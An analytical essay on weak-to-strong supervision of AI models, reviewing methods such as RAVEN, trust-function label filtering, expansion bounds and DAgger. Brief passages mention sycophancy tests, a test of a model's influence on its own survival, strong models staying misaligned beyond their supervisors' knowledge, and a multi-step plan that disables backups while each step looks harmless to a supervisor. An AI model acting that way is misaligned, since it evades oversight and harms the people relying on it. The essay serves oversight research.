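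The earlier limit on the gap between student and supervisor implies that a worse supervisor does not by itself cause amplification. Where the student did worse than its supervisor, it must have failed to reproduce some of the supervisor's correct labels. AlexNet's labels for badly distorted photographs may be too erratic to predict easily, which would make such failures more common. Jeon and colleagues do not report the disagreement rates needed to check this.

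Camelyon17 has only two labels, so the disagreement identity constrains how often the supervisor was wrong when the two disagreed. The student was 0.93 points more accurate than its supervisor, so D(2ρ − 1) = 0.0093. If they disagreed on 20% of the slides (D = 0.20), the supervisor was wrong in 52% of the disagreements (ρ = 0.52). If they disagreed on 5%, it was wrong in 59%. Disagreements unrelated to the correct label would have given 33%, the supervisor's error rate. So the student corrected its supervisor selectively, but unless D was very small, its new mistakes cancelled most of the benefit.

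### RAVEN: learning which supervisor to follow

Under shift, supervisors that look equally good can turn out very different. Jeon and colleagues trained several AlexNets that differed mainly in their random starting points and had about the same accuracy on familiar data. On the new iWildCam cameras, their accuracies had a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points, compared with 0.8 on unshifted ImageNet. This suggests using several supervisors and finding out which to follow. Their method, RAVEN, works as follows:

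1. Train several supervisors, usually three, and have each label the new data.
2. Find the easy examples, meaning those on which all supervisors give the same answer.
3. Train the student on the easy examples only, giving every supervisor the same weight. This phase takes between 10% and 50% of the training steps.
4. Continue on all examples, with the weighted average of the supervisors' answers as the label. At each step, adjust both the student and the weights to bring the student's prediction and the weighted average closer together.
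5. After each adjustment, rescale the weights so that they stay positive and sum to 1.

The weights move towards the supervisors to whose answers the student already assigns high probability. Suppose the student typically gives supervisor A's answers a probability of 0.6 and supervisor B's 0.3. If each supervisor is confident in its answer, the loss is roughly the weighted average of −ln 0.6 = 0.51 and −ln 0.3 = 1.20, so moving weight from B to A lowers it. Training starts with the easy examples because an untrained student would favour whichever supervisor happened to resemble its random initial guesses.

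RAVEN finds the best supervisor only if the student's early predictions are good. The theoretical argument for it assumes that the average of the supervisors resembles the most accurate one. If two of three supervisors make the same mistake, the average will tend to resemble those two, and the weights may shift towards them.

In most runs, the most accurate supervisor did end up with the highest weight, even though the method uses no correct labels to set the weights. These are accuracies on the shifted data, except for the last row, which gives win rates:

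| Task | One supervisor | Average of three | RAVEN with three | Correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 46.8% | 49.4% | 52.8% | 94.8% |
| Camelyon17 | 67.8% | 72.2% | 73.7% | 97.9% |
| FMoW | 25.7% | 27.5% | 29.5% | 59.7% |
| Amazon, Llama 8B | 68.6% | 68.5% | 71.1% | 72.2% |
| Amazon, Qwen 7B | 67.7% | 67.6% | 70.2% | 70.8% |
| Exams, Meditron 70B | 27.6% | 26.1% | 27.7% | 36.4% |
| Harmlessness | 61.4% | 62.7% | 64.0% | 67.0% |

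The 55% improvement over simple averaging that Jeon and colleagues report for images is a relative gain in PGR, which rose from 10.4% to 16.1%. Average accuracy rose by 2.3 percentage points, from 49.7% to 52.0%, while correct labels would have given about 84%. The gains on Amazon reviews are more impressive because RAVEN closed most of the small remaining gap. On the exams, it added half a point or less to what a single supervisor achieved.

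On the corrupted photographs, RAVEN mostly prevented amplification, reducing the number of corruptions with negative PGR from 14 to 2. But it recovered little of the lost gain. Its student beat the supervisor by at most about one point, except on changes in saturation and brightness.

More than half of the improvement on the three image datasets came from using several supervisors instead of one. Averaging three supervisors raised accuracy by 2.9 points, and learned weights with the easy start added another 2.3. RAVEN (52.0%) did about as well as a student trained only on the best of the three supervisors (51.7%), which can be identified only with correct labels. RAVEN was least likely to find the best supervisor when the supervisors differed most in accuracy, which is also when the choice matters most.

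Supervisors that differ only in their random starts are a poor model of different people. Radiologists who trained at the same hospital, for example, may all misread a new scanner's images in the same way, and RAVEN would then treat their shared mistakes as easy examples. Jeon and colleagues acknowledge that random starts may not capture the diversity of human annotators, and they also tried supervisors with different architectures. With those supervisors, RAVEN's average PGR was 9.7%, compared with 5.3% for the best alternative. Nearly all of that lead came from FMoW, and RAVEN was slightly behind on iWildCam.

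Li and Cai prove a more general limit. For squared loss and linear students, disagreements between supervisors show how their errors differ but not the error they all share, which can change which weights are best. They give an example of two indistinguishable worlds, where the best weights are 5/8 and 3/8 in one and 3/8 and 5/8 in the other. The theorem does not directly cover RAVEN, which uses a different loss, but RAVEN sets its weights from the same kind of information.

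The most accurate supervisor is not always the most useful to a student. In one of Li and Cai's simulations, the correlation between a supervisor's accuracy and its value to the student was 0.70 when errors had no particular structure and 0.34 when they did.

A few correct labels from the new data would help a lot. In Li and Cai's setting with three supervisors, the expected loss from choosing imperfect weights is at most 2v²/n, where n is the number of correct labels and v² is an upper limit on their average squared value. If the labels are +1 and −1, then v² = 1, so with 100 labels this loss is at most 0.02, compared with an error of 1 for always answering 0.

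### Does shift amplify errors? A citation that does not fit

Another approach is to discard the labels that are probably wrong. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) justifies this partly by claiming that distribution shift often amplifies the errors in weak labels, at one point using the word "catastrophically". It cites *Fine-Tuning Pre-trained Language Model with Weak Supervision* (Yu, Zuo and colleagues, 2020) for this claim, but that paper did not test distribution shift.

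Yu and colleagues used simple rules as supervisors, such as one that marks a review containing "terrible" as negative. They trained RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on the rules' labels and tested it on the same seven datasets. They were concerned about self-training, because a model's own wrong answers become its next training labels. When they removed the safeguards against this, accuracy at sorting questions by type rose and then dropped sharply, as repeated training amplified the errors even though the data had not changed.

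Their results for ordinary training suggest the opposite, since RoBERTa scored higher than the rules on six of the seven datasets. The closest thing to a shift is that the rules match only some inputs, so the model has to generalise to the rest. RoBERTa gained most on the two datasets where the rules matched the smallest share of inputs, although this is partly because the rules give no answer for inputs they do not match. Jeon and colleagues' corrupted photographs would have been a better source for the claim, but the amplification there was under two points.

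### Filtering labels by the supervisor's hidden states

A trust function is a small network that predicts whether a supervisor's answer is right. Its input is the supervisor's hidden state, the list of numbers in the supervisor's last layer when it finishes its answer. Uzunoğlu and colleagues train the trust function on a dataset with correct labels, which show whether each of the supervisor's answers is right. They then apply it to new data without correct labels, keep the answers with the highest scores and train the student on those. They hope that a model's internal state reflects the correctness of an answer better than its stated confidence does.

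For general knowledge, they trained the trust function on MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice questions, and applied it to five other question sets. These are the results with OLMo2-1B as the supervisor and OLMo2-13B as the student. The AUC measures how well the trust function separates right answers from wrong ones.

| Question set | AUC | Supervisor | Untrained student | Unfiltered labels | Filtered labels | Correct labels |
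|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.996 | 33.4% | 70.2% | 72.6% | 73.2% | 73.0% |
| ARC-Easy | 0.998 | 50.1% | 84.5% | 88.9% | 91.9% | 92.0% |
| OpenBookQA | 1.000 | 33.4% | 65.4% | 54.2% | 78.8% | 80.0% |
| SciQ | 0.781 | 60.3% | 86.6% | 90.8% | 92.5% | 90.7% |
| SocialIQA | 0.689 | 38.5% | 62.2% | 67.0% | 68.1% | 70.3% |
| Average | 0.893 | 43.1% | 73.8% | 74.7% | 80.9% | 81.2% |

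On average, students trained on filtered labels scored within 0.3 points of those trained on correct labels. Across eight pairs of supervisor and student, training on filtered labels was significantly better in one, significantly worse in two, and not significantly different in five.

Before any training on the supervisor's labels, the student already beat its supervisor by 30.7 points, a PGR of 30.7/38.1, or 81%. Training on unfiltered labels raised PGR only to 83%, and filtering raised it to 99%. Beating the supervisor is therefore no evidence that the student learned anything from the supervisor's labels. Uzunoğlu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring progress from the untrained student's performance. On that measure, training on unfiltered labels recovered 12% of the possible gain, and training on filtered labels recovered 96%.

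On OpenBookQA, training on the unfiltered labels reduced the student's accuracy from 65.4% before training to 54.2%, a clear case of negative transfer. PGR was still about 45%, so the loss is visible only when the student is compared with its untrained baseline. Jeon and colleagues give no untrained scores for their language models, so similar losses could have gone unnoticed in their text results.

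The AUCs near 1 on three of the question sets are suspicious. With a different supervisor, Qwen3-0.6B, which also had near-perfect AUCs on those three sets, the trust function averaged 0.92 on question sets it wasn't trained on, but only 0.82 when the researchers trained and tested it within a single set. It therefore seems to have worked better under shift than without it. Uzunoğlu and colleagues attribute the difference to the size of MMLU, from which they had about 100,000 labelled questions.

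Overlapping data could also explain it. MMLU's main training file includes questions from ARC and OpenBookQA, according to the dataset description in GitCode's *cais mmlu*. The file list of another copy, Hugging Face's *mmmlu*, also includes both. TensorFlow's *hendrycks_test* lists 99,842 questions in this training file, the same number that Uzunoğlu and colleagues used. The trust function may therefore have trained on some of the questions it later scored. This is an inference from the file lists, not an established error, but it fits the pattern. On SciQ and SocialIQA, which the lists do not mention, the AUCs are 0.69 to 0.85 across the two supervisors.

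This affects how effective the filter appears under shift. For the 13B student, filtering improved on unfiltered labels by 6.2 points on average, but most of this came from a 24.6-point gain on OpenBookQA. The gains on SciQ and SocialIQA were 1.7 and 1.1 points.

### Mathematics, and a change of format

The mathematics experiments avoid this overlap. Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the trust function on MATH, a set of competition problems, and applied it to the supervisor's answers on the harder Omni-MATH. They then trained the student by reinforcement learning on the answers the function kept, and tested it on AIME, an American mathematics competition. With Qwen3-1.7B as the supervisor (4.3% accurate on AIME) and Qwen3-4B as the student, the student's accuracy was 10.9% before training, 19.6% with unfiltered labels, 22.0% with filtered labels and 22.9% with correct labels. For three other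 supervisor-student pairs, filtering added 0.6 or 0.7 points.

Unfiltered labels already did well here, which may be a peculiarity of Qwen models. Other researchers have found that these models can improve under reinforcement learning even when the rewards have little to do with correctness. To rule this out, Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran a test with Gemma 3-1B as the supervisor and Llama-3.1-8B as the student. They trained the trust function on GSM8K, a set of easier word problems, and applied it to MATH:

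| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Supervisor | 43.5% |
| Untrained student | 45.8% |
| Student with unfiltered labels | 43.0% |
| Student with filtered labels | 51.1% |
| Student with correct labels | 51.7% |

This is the most convincing result in the study because the student started only slightly better than its supervisor. Unfiltered labels lowered the student's score by 2.8 points, leaving it about half a point below the supervisor's, a gap of roughly three problems in 500. Filtered labels instead raised the student's score by 5.3 points.

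The trust function fails when the format of the task changes. Trained on chess puzzles, it averaged an AUC of 0.56 on the multiple-choice questions, barely better than guessing, compared with 0.92 when trained on MMLU. A trust function is a model trained on one distribution and applied to another, so it has its own d and λ, and we cannot tell from its scores when it has stopped working.

A sample of correct labels from the new data can reveal this. Uzunoğlu and colleagues describe how to choose the cut-off score from such a sample. With 3,000 labelled chess puzzles and no change in the data, they kept 16% of the supervisor's answers, and fewer than 10% of those were wrong. They could not formally guarantee the 10% limit after allowing for the number of cut-offs they had tried. Their main experiments also used correct labels to decide how many answers to keep for the multiple-choice questions.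 They kept as many as the supervisor had got right, which is the number a perfect filter would keep, up to a limit of 2,000.

### What filtering does to the bound

The theory explains poorly why these students succeed. On the five question sets, the 13B student trained on filtered labels was 37.8 percentage points more accurate than its supervisor, so the two must have disagreed on at least 37.8% of the questions. The supervisor was wrong on 56.9%. The upper bound on the student's error is the sum of these two rates, so it is at least 94.7%, while the student's actual error was 19.1%. The bound is this loose because it treats every disagreement as a possible new mistake, although most of them must have been corrections.

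Filtering lowers the supervisor's error on the examples it keeps. On SocialIQA, 75.5% of the labels that the filter kept were correct, although the supervisor was right on only 38.5% of the test questions. But these examples are no longer a random sample of Q, so filtering also adds a shift between the student's training and test data. To account for this shift, the bound would need another d and another λ, which Uzunoğlu and colleagues did not measure.

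The filter kept 416 of Qwen3-1.7B's answers to Omni-MATH problems. Of these, 57% were to problems in the easiest group, which makes up 12% of the whole set. The students that improved on AIME had trained mostly on these easy problems.

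## Labels on easy cases, use on hard ones

A supervisor can label only what it understands, so the labelled examples (Q) are the easy cases. The student also has to handle hard ones (T), so there is a support gap between Q and T.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) gives a small example in which Q and T do not overlap. The supervisor is a pair of keyword rules for film reviews. They label a review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" occurs more often. Otherwise they give no label. Half of the reviews in the IMDb collection are positive, but the rules label only 6% of the collection. Q is that 6%, and T is the other 94%.

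Two students learned from the rules' labels. One was a bag-of-words classifier, which sees only how often each word occurs. The other was a linear classifier on the features of SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers. These are their accuracies:

| Model | Labelled, negative (4% of reviews) | Labelled, positive (2%) | Unlabelled, negative (46%) | Unlabelled, positive (48%) |
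|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 89.5% | 67.1% | no answer | no answer |
| Bag-of-words student | 89.5% | 67.1% | 100.0% | 0.0% |
| SentenceBERT student | 95.5% | 69.1% | 85.8% | 74.9% |

The bag-of-words student copied the rules and labeled every review they didn't cover as negative, so it was right on 50.1% of all reviews. It would have reached 84.9% with correct labels, but two words were enough to fit the rules' labels perfectly, so training did not push it to use any others. The SentenceBERT student reached 81.8% overall, against 89.4% with correct labels. It corrected more than half of the rules' errors on negative reviews, but its gain on positive reviews was only two points, less than the variation between training runs.

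### Why the older tools fail

Importance weighting cannot help here. Every review either always gets a label or never does, so no labelled review occurs in T and every labelled review gets a weight of zero.

Theorem 2 does no better for the bag-of-words class. The class contains a model that follows the rules and predicts "positive" whenever they abstain, and another that follows them but predicts "negative" in those cases. The two models agree on every labelled review and disagree on every unlabelled one, so d takes its maximum value of 2.

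Bounds designed for rule-based labels have a different problem. Lang and colleagues apply one to this example, assuming that the rules have the same error rate α in both classes and label the same share of each. The bound on the student's error becomes

(labelled share) · 4α(1 − α) + (unlabelled share)

The factor 4α(1 − α) is larger than α whenever α is below ¾, so the bound cannot show that the student corrects its supervisor. The rules err on about 18% of the reviews they label, which makes α = 0.18, the factor 0.59 and the whole bound 0.98. The bound counts every unlabelled review as an error, although guessing would get half of them right.

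An error bound that holds for every student that fits the labels cannot be lower than the rules' error on the labelled reviews, because it must also hold for the bag-of-words student, whose error there equals the rules' error. A tighter bound for the SentenceBERT student has to use a property that the bag-of-words student lacks.

### Neighbours and expansion

Lang and colleagues use consistency across paraphrases. One of their examples is a negative review that calls watching the film "an incredible burden", which the rules mark as positive. If a paraphrase changes this to "a horrible burden", the rules mark it as negative. A student that gives both versions the same answer cannot match both labels. If it has learned from many other reviews that such complaints are negative, it will disagree with the incorrect label.

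The theory needs three definitions:

- The neighbourhood N(x) of an input x is a set of inputs related to it, such as its fluent paraphrases or all texts with similar features. If x′ is a neighbour of x, then x is a neighbour of x′.
- A student is robust on average if it rarely gives an input and a random neighbour different answers. If this happens with probability at most γ, then for any η above zero, at most a share γ/η of inputs have neighbourhoods in which the student changes its answer more than a share η of the time. With γ = 0.02 and η = 0.2, that is at most 10% of inputs.
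- Let A and B be two groups of inputs. They satisfy (c,q)-expansion if every subset U that makes up more than a share q of B has neighbours that make up more than c times as large a share of A. With c = 0.8 and q = 0.1, a subset containing half of B must have neighbours in more than 40% of A.

Expansion only has to hold for the sets of right answers, or of mistakes, that some student in the class could produce. If students are robust only on average, these sets must also still have many neighbours when we ignore any small share η of the connections. Earlier work on expansion mostly required adversarial robustness, meaning that no neighbour changes the student's answer, which is true of few ordinary students.

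### Correcting the supervisor's labels

Take only inputs with the same correct label, such as the negative reviews. Let α be the supervisor's error rate on the labelled ones, which has to be below one half, and D the rate at which the student and supervisor disagree there. If κ is the share of inputs on which the student corrects the supervisor, the disagreement identity gives

ε_Q(s) = α + D − 2κ

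Expansion puts a lower limit on κ. Suppose for now that the student never changes its answer within a neighbourhood. Among the correctly labelled reviews, it gets some share right. The neighbours of these reviews make up at least c times that share of the mislabelled ones, and the student must be right there too because it gives neighbours the same answer. A little algebra turns this into

κ ≥ αc′(1 − ε_Q(s)), where c′ = c / (1 − α + cα)

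Substituting this into the identity gives the bound of Lang and colleagues for a fully robust student:

ε_Q(s) ≤ [D − α(2c′ − 1)] / (1 − 2c′α)

If the student is not robust on a share ν of the inputs, the numerator grows by 2c′αν. The theorem also requires that the share of inputs where the student disagrees with the supervisor or is not robust be at most 1 − q − α.

For the labelled negative reviews, α is 0.11, D is 0.12 and the measured c is 0.848. Then c′ = 0.848/0.983 = 0.862, and with ν = 0

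ε_Q(s) ≤ (0.12 − 0.11 × 0.725) / (1 − 0.190) = 0.050

The triangle inequality alone would give 0.11 + 0.12 = 0.23. The theory's bound is lower because at least 9 of the 12 percentage points of disagreement must be corrections, so at most 3 can be new mistakes. Like the misfit theorem, the bound counts part of the disagreement in the student's favour.

The bag-of-words student is consistent with the theorem. It always agrees with the rules, but it changes its answer whenever a paraphrase swaps one keyword for the other, so ν is large.

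### Covering inputs without labels

The second bound concerns inputs that the supervisor left unlabelled. If a robust student is wrong on many unlabelled reviews, it is also wrong on their labelled neighbours. Where the supervisor labelled those neighbours correctly, the mistakes show up as disagreement, and training keeps disagreement small. For inputs with the same correct label, the bound is

ε_T(s) ≤ (1 + α/(1 − 2α)) · ν + max{ q , (D − cα) / (c(1 − 2α)) }

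Here α and D come from the labelled inputs, and ν is now the share of unlabelled inputs on which the student is not robust. The unlabelled inputs need enough neighbours among both the correctly labelled and the mislabelled inputs. The bound applies only if D + ν is below c(1 − q − α).

The bound depends heavily on c. Suppose the supervisor errs on 10% of the labelled inputs, the student disagrees with it on 12%, the student is fully robust and q is negligible. The student's error on the unlabelled inputs is then at most 6% if c = 0.8, 18% if c = 0.5 and 63% if c = 0.2. If c is below about 0.13, there is no guarantee.

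Neither d nor λ appears in this bound. Labelled and unlabelled inputs need not overlap, provided that there are enough connections between them. The interleaved points on a line lack such connections. Every target point lies close to source points, but these all have the opposite correct label, so the theorem gives no guarantee.

### How well the assumptions hold for film reviews

To measure c, Lang and colleagues generated neighbours with a paraphrase model and GPT-4. They trained the SentenceBERT student five times on different subsets of the labelled reviews and took the lowest expansion they found. For the unlabelled reviews, they used a version of the second bound that allows separate values of c for correctly labelled and mislabelled neighbours.

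| Reviews | Measured c | Rules' error on labelled reviews | Bound on student's error | Student's highest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled, negative | 0.85 | 11% | 5% | 4% |
| Labelled, positive | 0.50 | 33% | 37% | 35% |
| Unlabelled, negative | 0.16 and 0.98 | 11% | 37% | 16% |
| Unlabelled, positive | 0.75 and 0.55 | 33% | 33% | 29% |

The bounds correctly separate the group where the student improves on the rules in every run from the group where it sometimes does not. (The 4% is slightly too low to be consistent with the average accuracy of 95.5% in the same paper, which implies an average error of 4.5%.)

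These values omit the ν term. For the labelled negative reviews, including it would raise the bound above the rules' own error of 11% if ν exceeded about 26%. The measured c assumes full robustness, so ν must include every review for which even one paraphrase changes the student's answer. That share could easily be more than a quarter. Five training runs may also miss the student with the lowest expansion.

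Measuring c, like measuring λ, requires correct labels. Lang and colleagues needed them to identify the student's mistakes and to check that each paraphrase kept the sentiment of the original. They prove that c can be estimated from a finite sample, with an error that shrinks as the sample grows, but someone still has to label that sample correctly. This is easy for film reviews, but when nobody can check the work, one has to argue for expansion from how the hard cases relate to the easy ones.

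### Training on easy questions

Experiments with language models have tested the support gap directly. Most train the student on correct labels for easy questions and then test it on hard ones, so they leave out the supervisor's mistakes.

Early results were encouraging. *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks* divided questions by several measures of hardness, then tested models on hard questions after giving them either easy or hard training examples. With the examples in its prompt, Llama-2-70B did about equally well with easy and hard ones, and showed no difference on the multiple-choice questions of ARC and MMLU. Easy examples seemed to work less well on the word problems of GSM8K, although they were as good as hard ones when the test covered all levels. The proposed explanation is that the model had learned the tasks in pretraining, and a few examples of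 any difficulty were enough to bring out this knowledge.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (2025) disputes this. It trains models on one level of difficulty and tests them on levels much further away, whereas earlier comparisons may have covered only neighbouring levels. Models did best when the training and test questions were similarly difficult, and the benefit of training shrank as the gap widened. This held across model families, sizes and datasets. The paper suggests that several earlier studies, including the one with Llama-2-70B, overestimated how well training transfers from easy questions to hard ones and from hard to easy.

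Both results can be right. If "hard" means the harder part of an ordinary school exam, many hard questions have easy counterparts that use the same facts. When the gap in difficulty is larger, fewer hard questions have such counterparts. Expansion theory would then predict worse performance on hard questions, since its guarantee weakens as hard inputs have fewer labelled neighbours. But neither study measured expansion, and a student might also fail on the hardest questions because it lacks the ability to solve them.

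The larger gap matters more for oversight because people want to train the student on work they can check and then rely on it for work they can't check. The difference between these two kinds of work will probably grow as models improve.

### Other gaps between training and use

The cases a model is used on can differ from the labelled ones in more than difficulty. *Generalization Analogies* (2023) introduced GENIES, a testbed for extending oversight to domains where results are hard to measure. Each test trains a model on one kind of data that people can label and evaluates it on another, for example from easy to hard code or from history textbooks to historical fiction.

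The testbed compares several training methods by a score called differential elicitation, on which higher is better. These are the scores for LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small number of added weights, and for a random baseline:

| Training data | Test data | LoRA | Random baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy instructions | Hard instructions | 0.18 | −0.15 |
| Easy code | Hard code | −0.06 | −0.28 |
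| Low-quality answers | High-quality answers | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Short answers | Long answers | 0.00 | 0.52 |

LoRA beat the random baseline on both changes in difficulty but did worse than it on the changes in quality and length. One possible reason for the worse results is that the fine-tuned model learned something about the training answers that no longer helped on the test answers, as the bag-of-words student did with its two keywords.

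No method was consistently best. When the training data were general instructions and knowledge questions and the test was for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), LoRA scored −0.10, while LAT, which reads the model's internal representations, scored 0.41. On a test about the model's influence on its own survival, LoRA scored 0.30 and LAT 0.03. These models are now old, so the scores are weak evidence about current ones. Still, someone without correct labels from the test domain would have had no reliable way to choose the right method.

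### Judging research proposals

Expansion theory also assumes that the supervisor correctly labels most of the cases it accepts. This is hard to verify for open-ended work such as research, where there may be no answer key.

Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how well people and models judge proposals for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the proposals. For each research question, four safety researchers scored the proposals individually on a scale from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores. Agreement between researchers was only 53% before the discussion. It rose to 68% after the discussion among preferences that the researchers held with strong confidence. Keeping only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points left 92 pairs, with an estimated agreement of 77%. (A more usual measure gives 83%, but it covers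 only 50 of the pairs.)

If two judges are equally accurate and err independently, 77% agreement implies that each is right about 87% of the time. If they share mistakes, they could agree just as often and be much less accurate.

The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the researchers' labels on 60% of the 92 pairs. Almost all models scored within two standard deviations of chance, including Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best models on general agentic benchmarks. Each score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the scores cannot rank the models reliably. Fable 5 agreed with the labels on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different research questions. If those 74 are among the 92, it agreed on only about 4 of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that, when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight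 to how well each one answers it.

A commenter on the version of *TASTE* posted to the forum LessWrong objected that neither side had enough time to form a considered opinion. The commenter estimated that researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, while Fable 5 used few tokens and could not search the web. Both might do better with more effort, and the gap between them might change.

The benchmark keeps only the pairs on which researchers were confident and the scores were far apart, so its labels cover the easy cases. A model trained on such pairs would then have to decide the close ones, where researchers disagree and the labels are least reliable.

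Models do much better when an experiment can settle the answer. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) gave models eight open-ended AI research problems and had them design experiments, which a separate coding agent ran. Models scored higher the less compute they needed to match the best attempt by a human expert. Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as that expert baseline (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The two benchmarks test different models and skills, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of having a measurable result. But they suggest that a model can surpass experts at designing experiments while models in general remain poor judges of which research is worth doing.

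### Asking for criticism instead of labels

A supervisor that cannot label a hard case may still give useful feedback on it. In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026), a strong model answered a question, a weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. On 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition, Qwen3-1.7B alone solved 40% and Qwen3-8B alone solved 71.7%. With criticism from the smaller model, the larger one solved 75%, two more problems than it solved alone.

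The gains were larger when each problem allowed 16 attempts and one correct answer was enough:

| Benchmark | Strong model alone | With a weak critic | With a deliberately bad critique |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science questions) | 83.8% | 90.4% | 83.3% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 77.8% | 90.8% | 88.0% |

For the last column, Jin and colleagues reused a critique that had turned a right answer into a wrong one, if one existed. On the science questions, this removed the whole gain, so the content of the criticism mattered. On IFEval, most of the gain remained, which suggests that it came mainly from having a second try. Having the strong model revise its answer without any critique would have tested this more directly.

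Training a model with critiques still requires correct labels. Jin and colleagues train the strong model only on critiques that lead to a correct revised answer, so someone has to know which answers are correct. No such check is needed when the model is used, but a misleading critique can then do harm unnoticed.

### When hard cases have labelled neighbours

The keyword rules are easy to correct because their mistakes depend on a word that a paraphrase can change. In general, expansion between correctly labelled and mislabelled inputs requires the supervisor to give different labels to neighbours whose correct label is the same. An inconsistent supervisor is therefore easier to correct than a consistent one with the same error rate. For example, a code reviewer who sometimes misses a bug because the explanation sounds confident will catch it when the same patch comes with a less confident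 explanation. If the reviewer has never heard of that kind of bug, they will approve every version, so the mislabelled patches will have no correctly labelled neighbours.

One can test for this kind of inconsistency without correct labels by showing the supervisor several rewordings of the same answer. If its labels vary, some of them are wrong, and a robust student may be able to correct them. If they never vary, the test doesn't show whether the supervisor is right or consistently wrong.

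To generalize to hard cases that the supervisor left unlabelled, the student needs easier versions with the same correct label. Such versions plausibly exist when the difficulty comes from length or quantity. A long proof with an invalid step has a short counterpart with the same invalid step, and a large program with a common security flaw has a small counterpart with the same flaw. The student must also treat the two versions alike, which depends on the features it uses. A student that judges proofs by their layout gains nothing from the short counterpart.

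Expansion is much less plausible when the feature that makes a case difficult also determines its label. Suppose a plan consists of twenty steps that are each harmless but together disable a company's backups. Any version short enough for the supervisor to understand may leave out the combination that makes the plan harmful. The supervisor then correctly labels the short version as safe. A student that treats the two versions as neighbours also approves the harmful long one, and greater robustness makes this mistake more likely.

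Research proposals probably fall between these cases. Some faults, such as a missing control group, look much the same in simple and complicated proposals. But the question of whether a new technique will work may have no easier version, and Baig and colleagues found that the researchers disagreed about this, among other things.

Jin and colleagues cite a study by Yang and colleagues (2025) that found the expected failure where labelled neighbours are missing. Strong models met their weak supervisors' standards on prompts within the supervisors' knowledge, but remained misaligned on prompts outside it.

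## Copying errors that build up over long tasks and chains of teachers

When the student acts, its answers affect which inputs it meets next, unlike in the cases so far. Suppose a coding agent learns from recordings of a programmer at work by predicting the programmer's next action at each point. If the agent then edits the wrong file, it will read an error message that the programmer never caused, and no recording shows how to respond. Q is now the distribution of situations the programmer gets into, and T is the distribution the agent gets into. The agent's own mistakes move T away from Q.

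### Why the cost can grow with the square of the length

*Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that these mistakes can compound. Suppose a task has n steps, each with a loss between 0 and 1. Let ε be the chance that the student's action differs from the supervisor's in a situation the supervisor would have reached, and assume for now that ε is the same at every step.

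As long as the student has matched every action, it is where the supervisor would have been. Each step therefore adds at most ε to the chance that the student has departed, which is at most tε by step t. After a departure the training data say nothing about what the student will do, so every later step may cost the full 1. The expected extra cost at step t is then at most tε, and over the whole task

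student's cost − supervisor's cost ≤ ε(1 + 2 + … + n) = εn(n + 1)/2

If the errors are spread unevenly over the steps and ε is their average, the limit becomes n²ε. The worst case occurs when the student makes all its errors at the first step.

The earlier limit on how far a student can be from its supervisor gives the same result. At step t, the term for the shift from Q to T is at most (t − 1)ε, and adding the disagreement on Q gives tε. Unlike in the earlier cases, the student's own errors create the shift.

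With ε = 0.01, the chance of at least one departure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%, over 10 steps and 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, over 100. If the student never recovers from a departure, it loses on average about half a step of the 10-step task and 37 steps of the 100-step task, so making the task 10 times longer increases the average loss about 70-fold.

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, note that the quadratic growth occurs in some problems. In one of their examples, due to Kääriäinen, a model predicts each item of a sequence from the item before it. It trains with the correct previous item but must use its own previous prediction in testing. With a 1% error rate in training, the formula for this example gives about 29 expected mistakes in a sequence of 100.

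### Asking the supervisor about the student's situations

More demonstrations of the same kind may not help, because a good supervisor rarely gets into the situations where the student needs advice. DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), the method that Ross and colleagues proposed, collects advice there:

1. Record the supervisor doing the task and train a student on the recordings.
2. Let the student do the task and record the situations it reaches.
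3. Ask the supervisor what it would have done in each of them.
4. Add these answers to the data, train a new student on everything collected so far, and return to step 2.
5. At the end, keep the student that does best in validation.

The guarantee depends on a number u, the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the supervisor takes over immediately afterwards. If a student disagrees with the supervisor at a rate ε in the situations the student itself reaches, then

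student's cost − supervisor's cost ≤ u · n · ε

The proof starts with the supervisor doing the whole task, then replaces the supervisor with the student one step at a time. Each replacement adds at most u to the total loss, and only if the two disagree at that step. With n = 100, ε = 0.01 and u = 3, the added loss is at most 3. But if a single mistake can ruin the whole task even if the supervisor takes over afterward, u can be as large as 100, and the limit is no better than n²ε.

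For suitable losses, DAgger needs a number of rounds roughly proportional to n to produce a student whose error in the situations it encounters is close to the lowest that any single model in the class could reach on all the situations collected. That lowest error may still be high if no model in the class can copy the supervisor everywhere.

In a racing game where the kart could fall off the track, a simple controller that learned only from a human's laps did not improve with more laps, since the laps were nearly all alike. With DAgger, it almost never fell off after 5 rounds and never did after 15. In a version of Super Mario Bros., the controller trained by ordinary imitation often got stuck against obstacles. Its supervisor always jumped well before reaching them, so the data contained no example of how to get free. Controllers trained with DAgger travelled an average of about 3,000 of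 the roughly 4,250 units in each stage. The gain was smaller in handwriting recognition, where the student's earlier answers affect only one part of the next input, the previous letter. Accuracy there rose from 83.6% to 85.5%.

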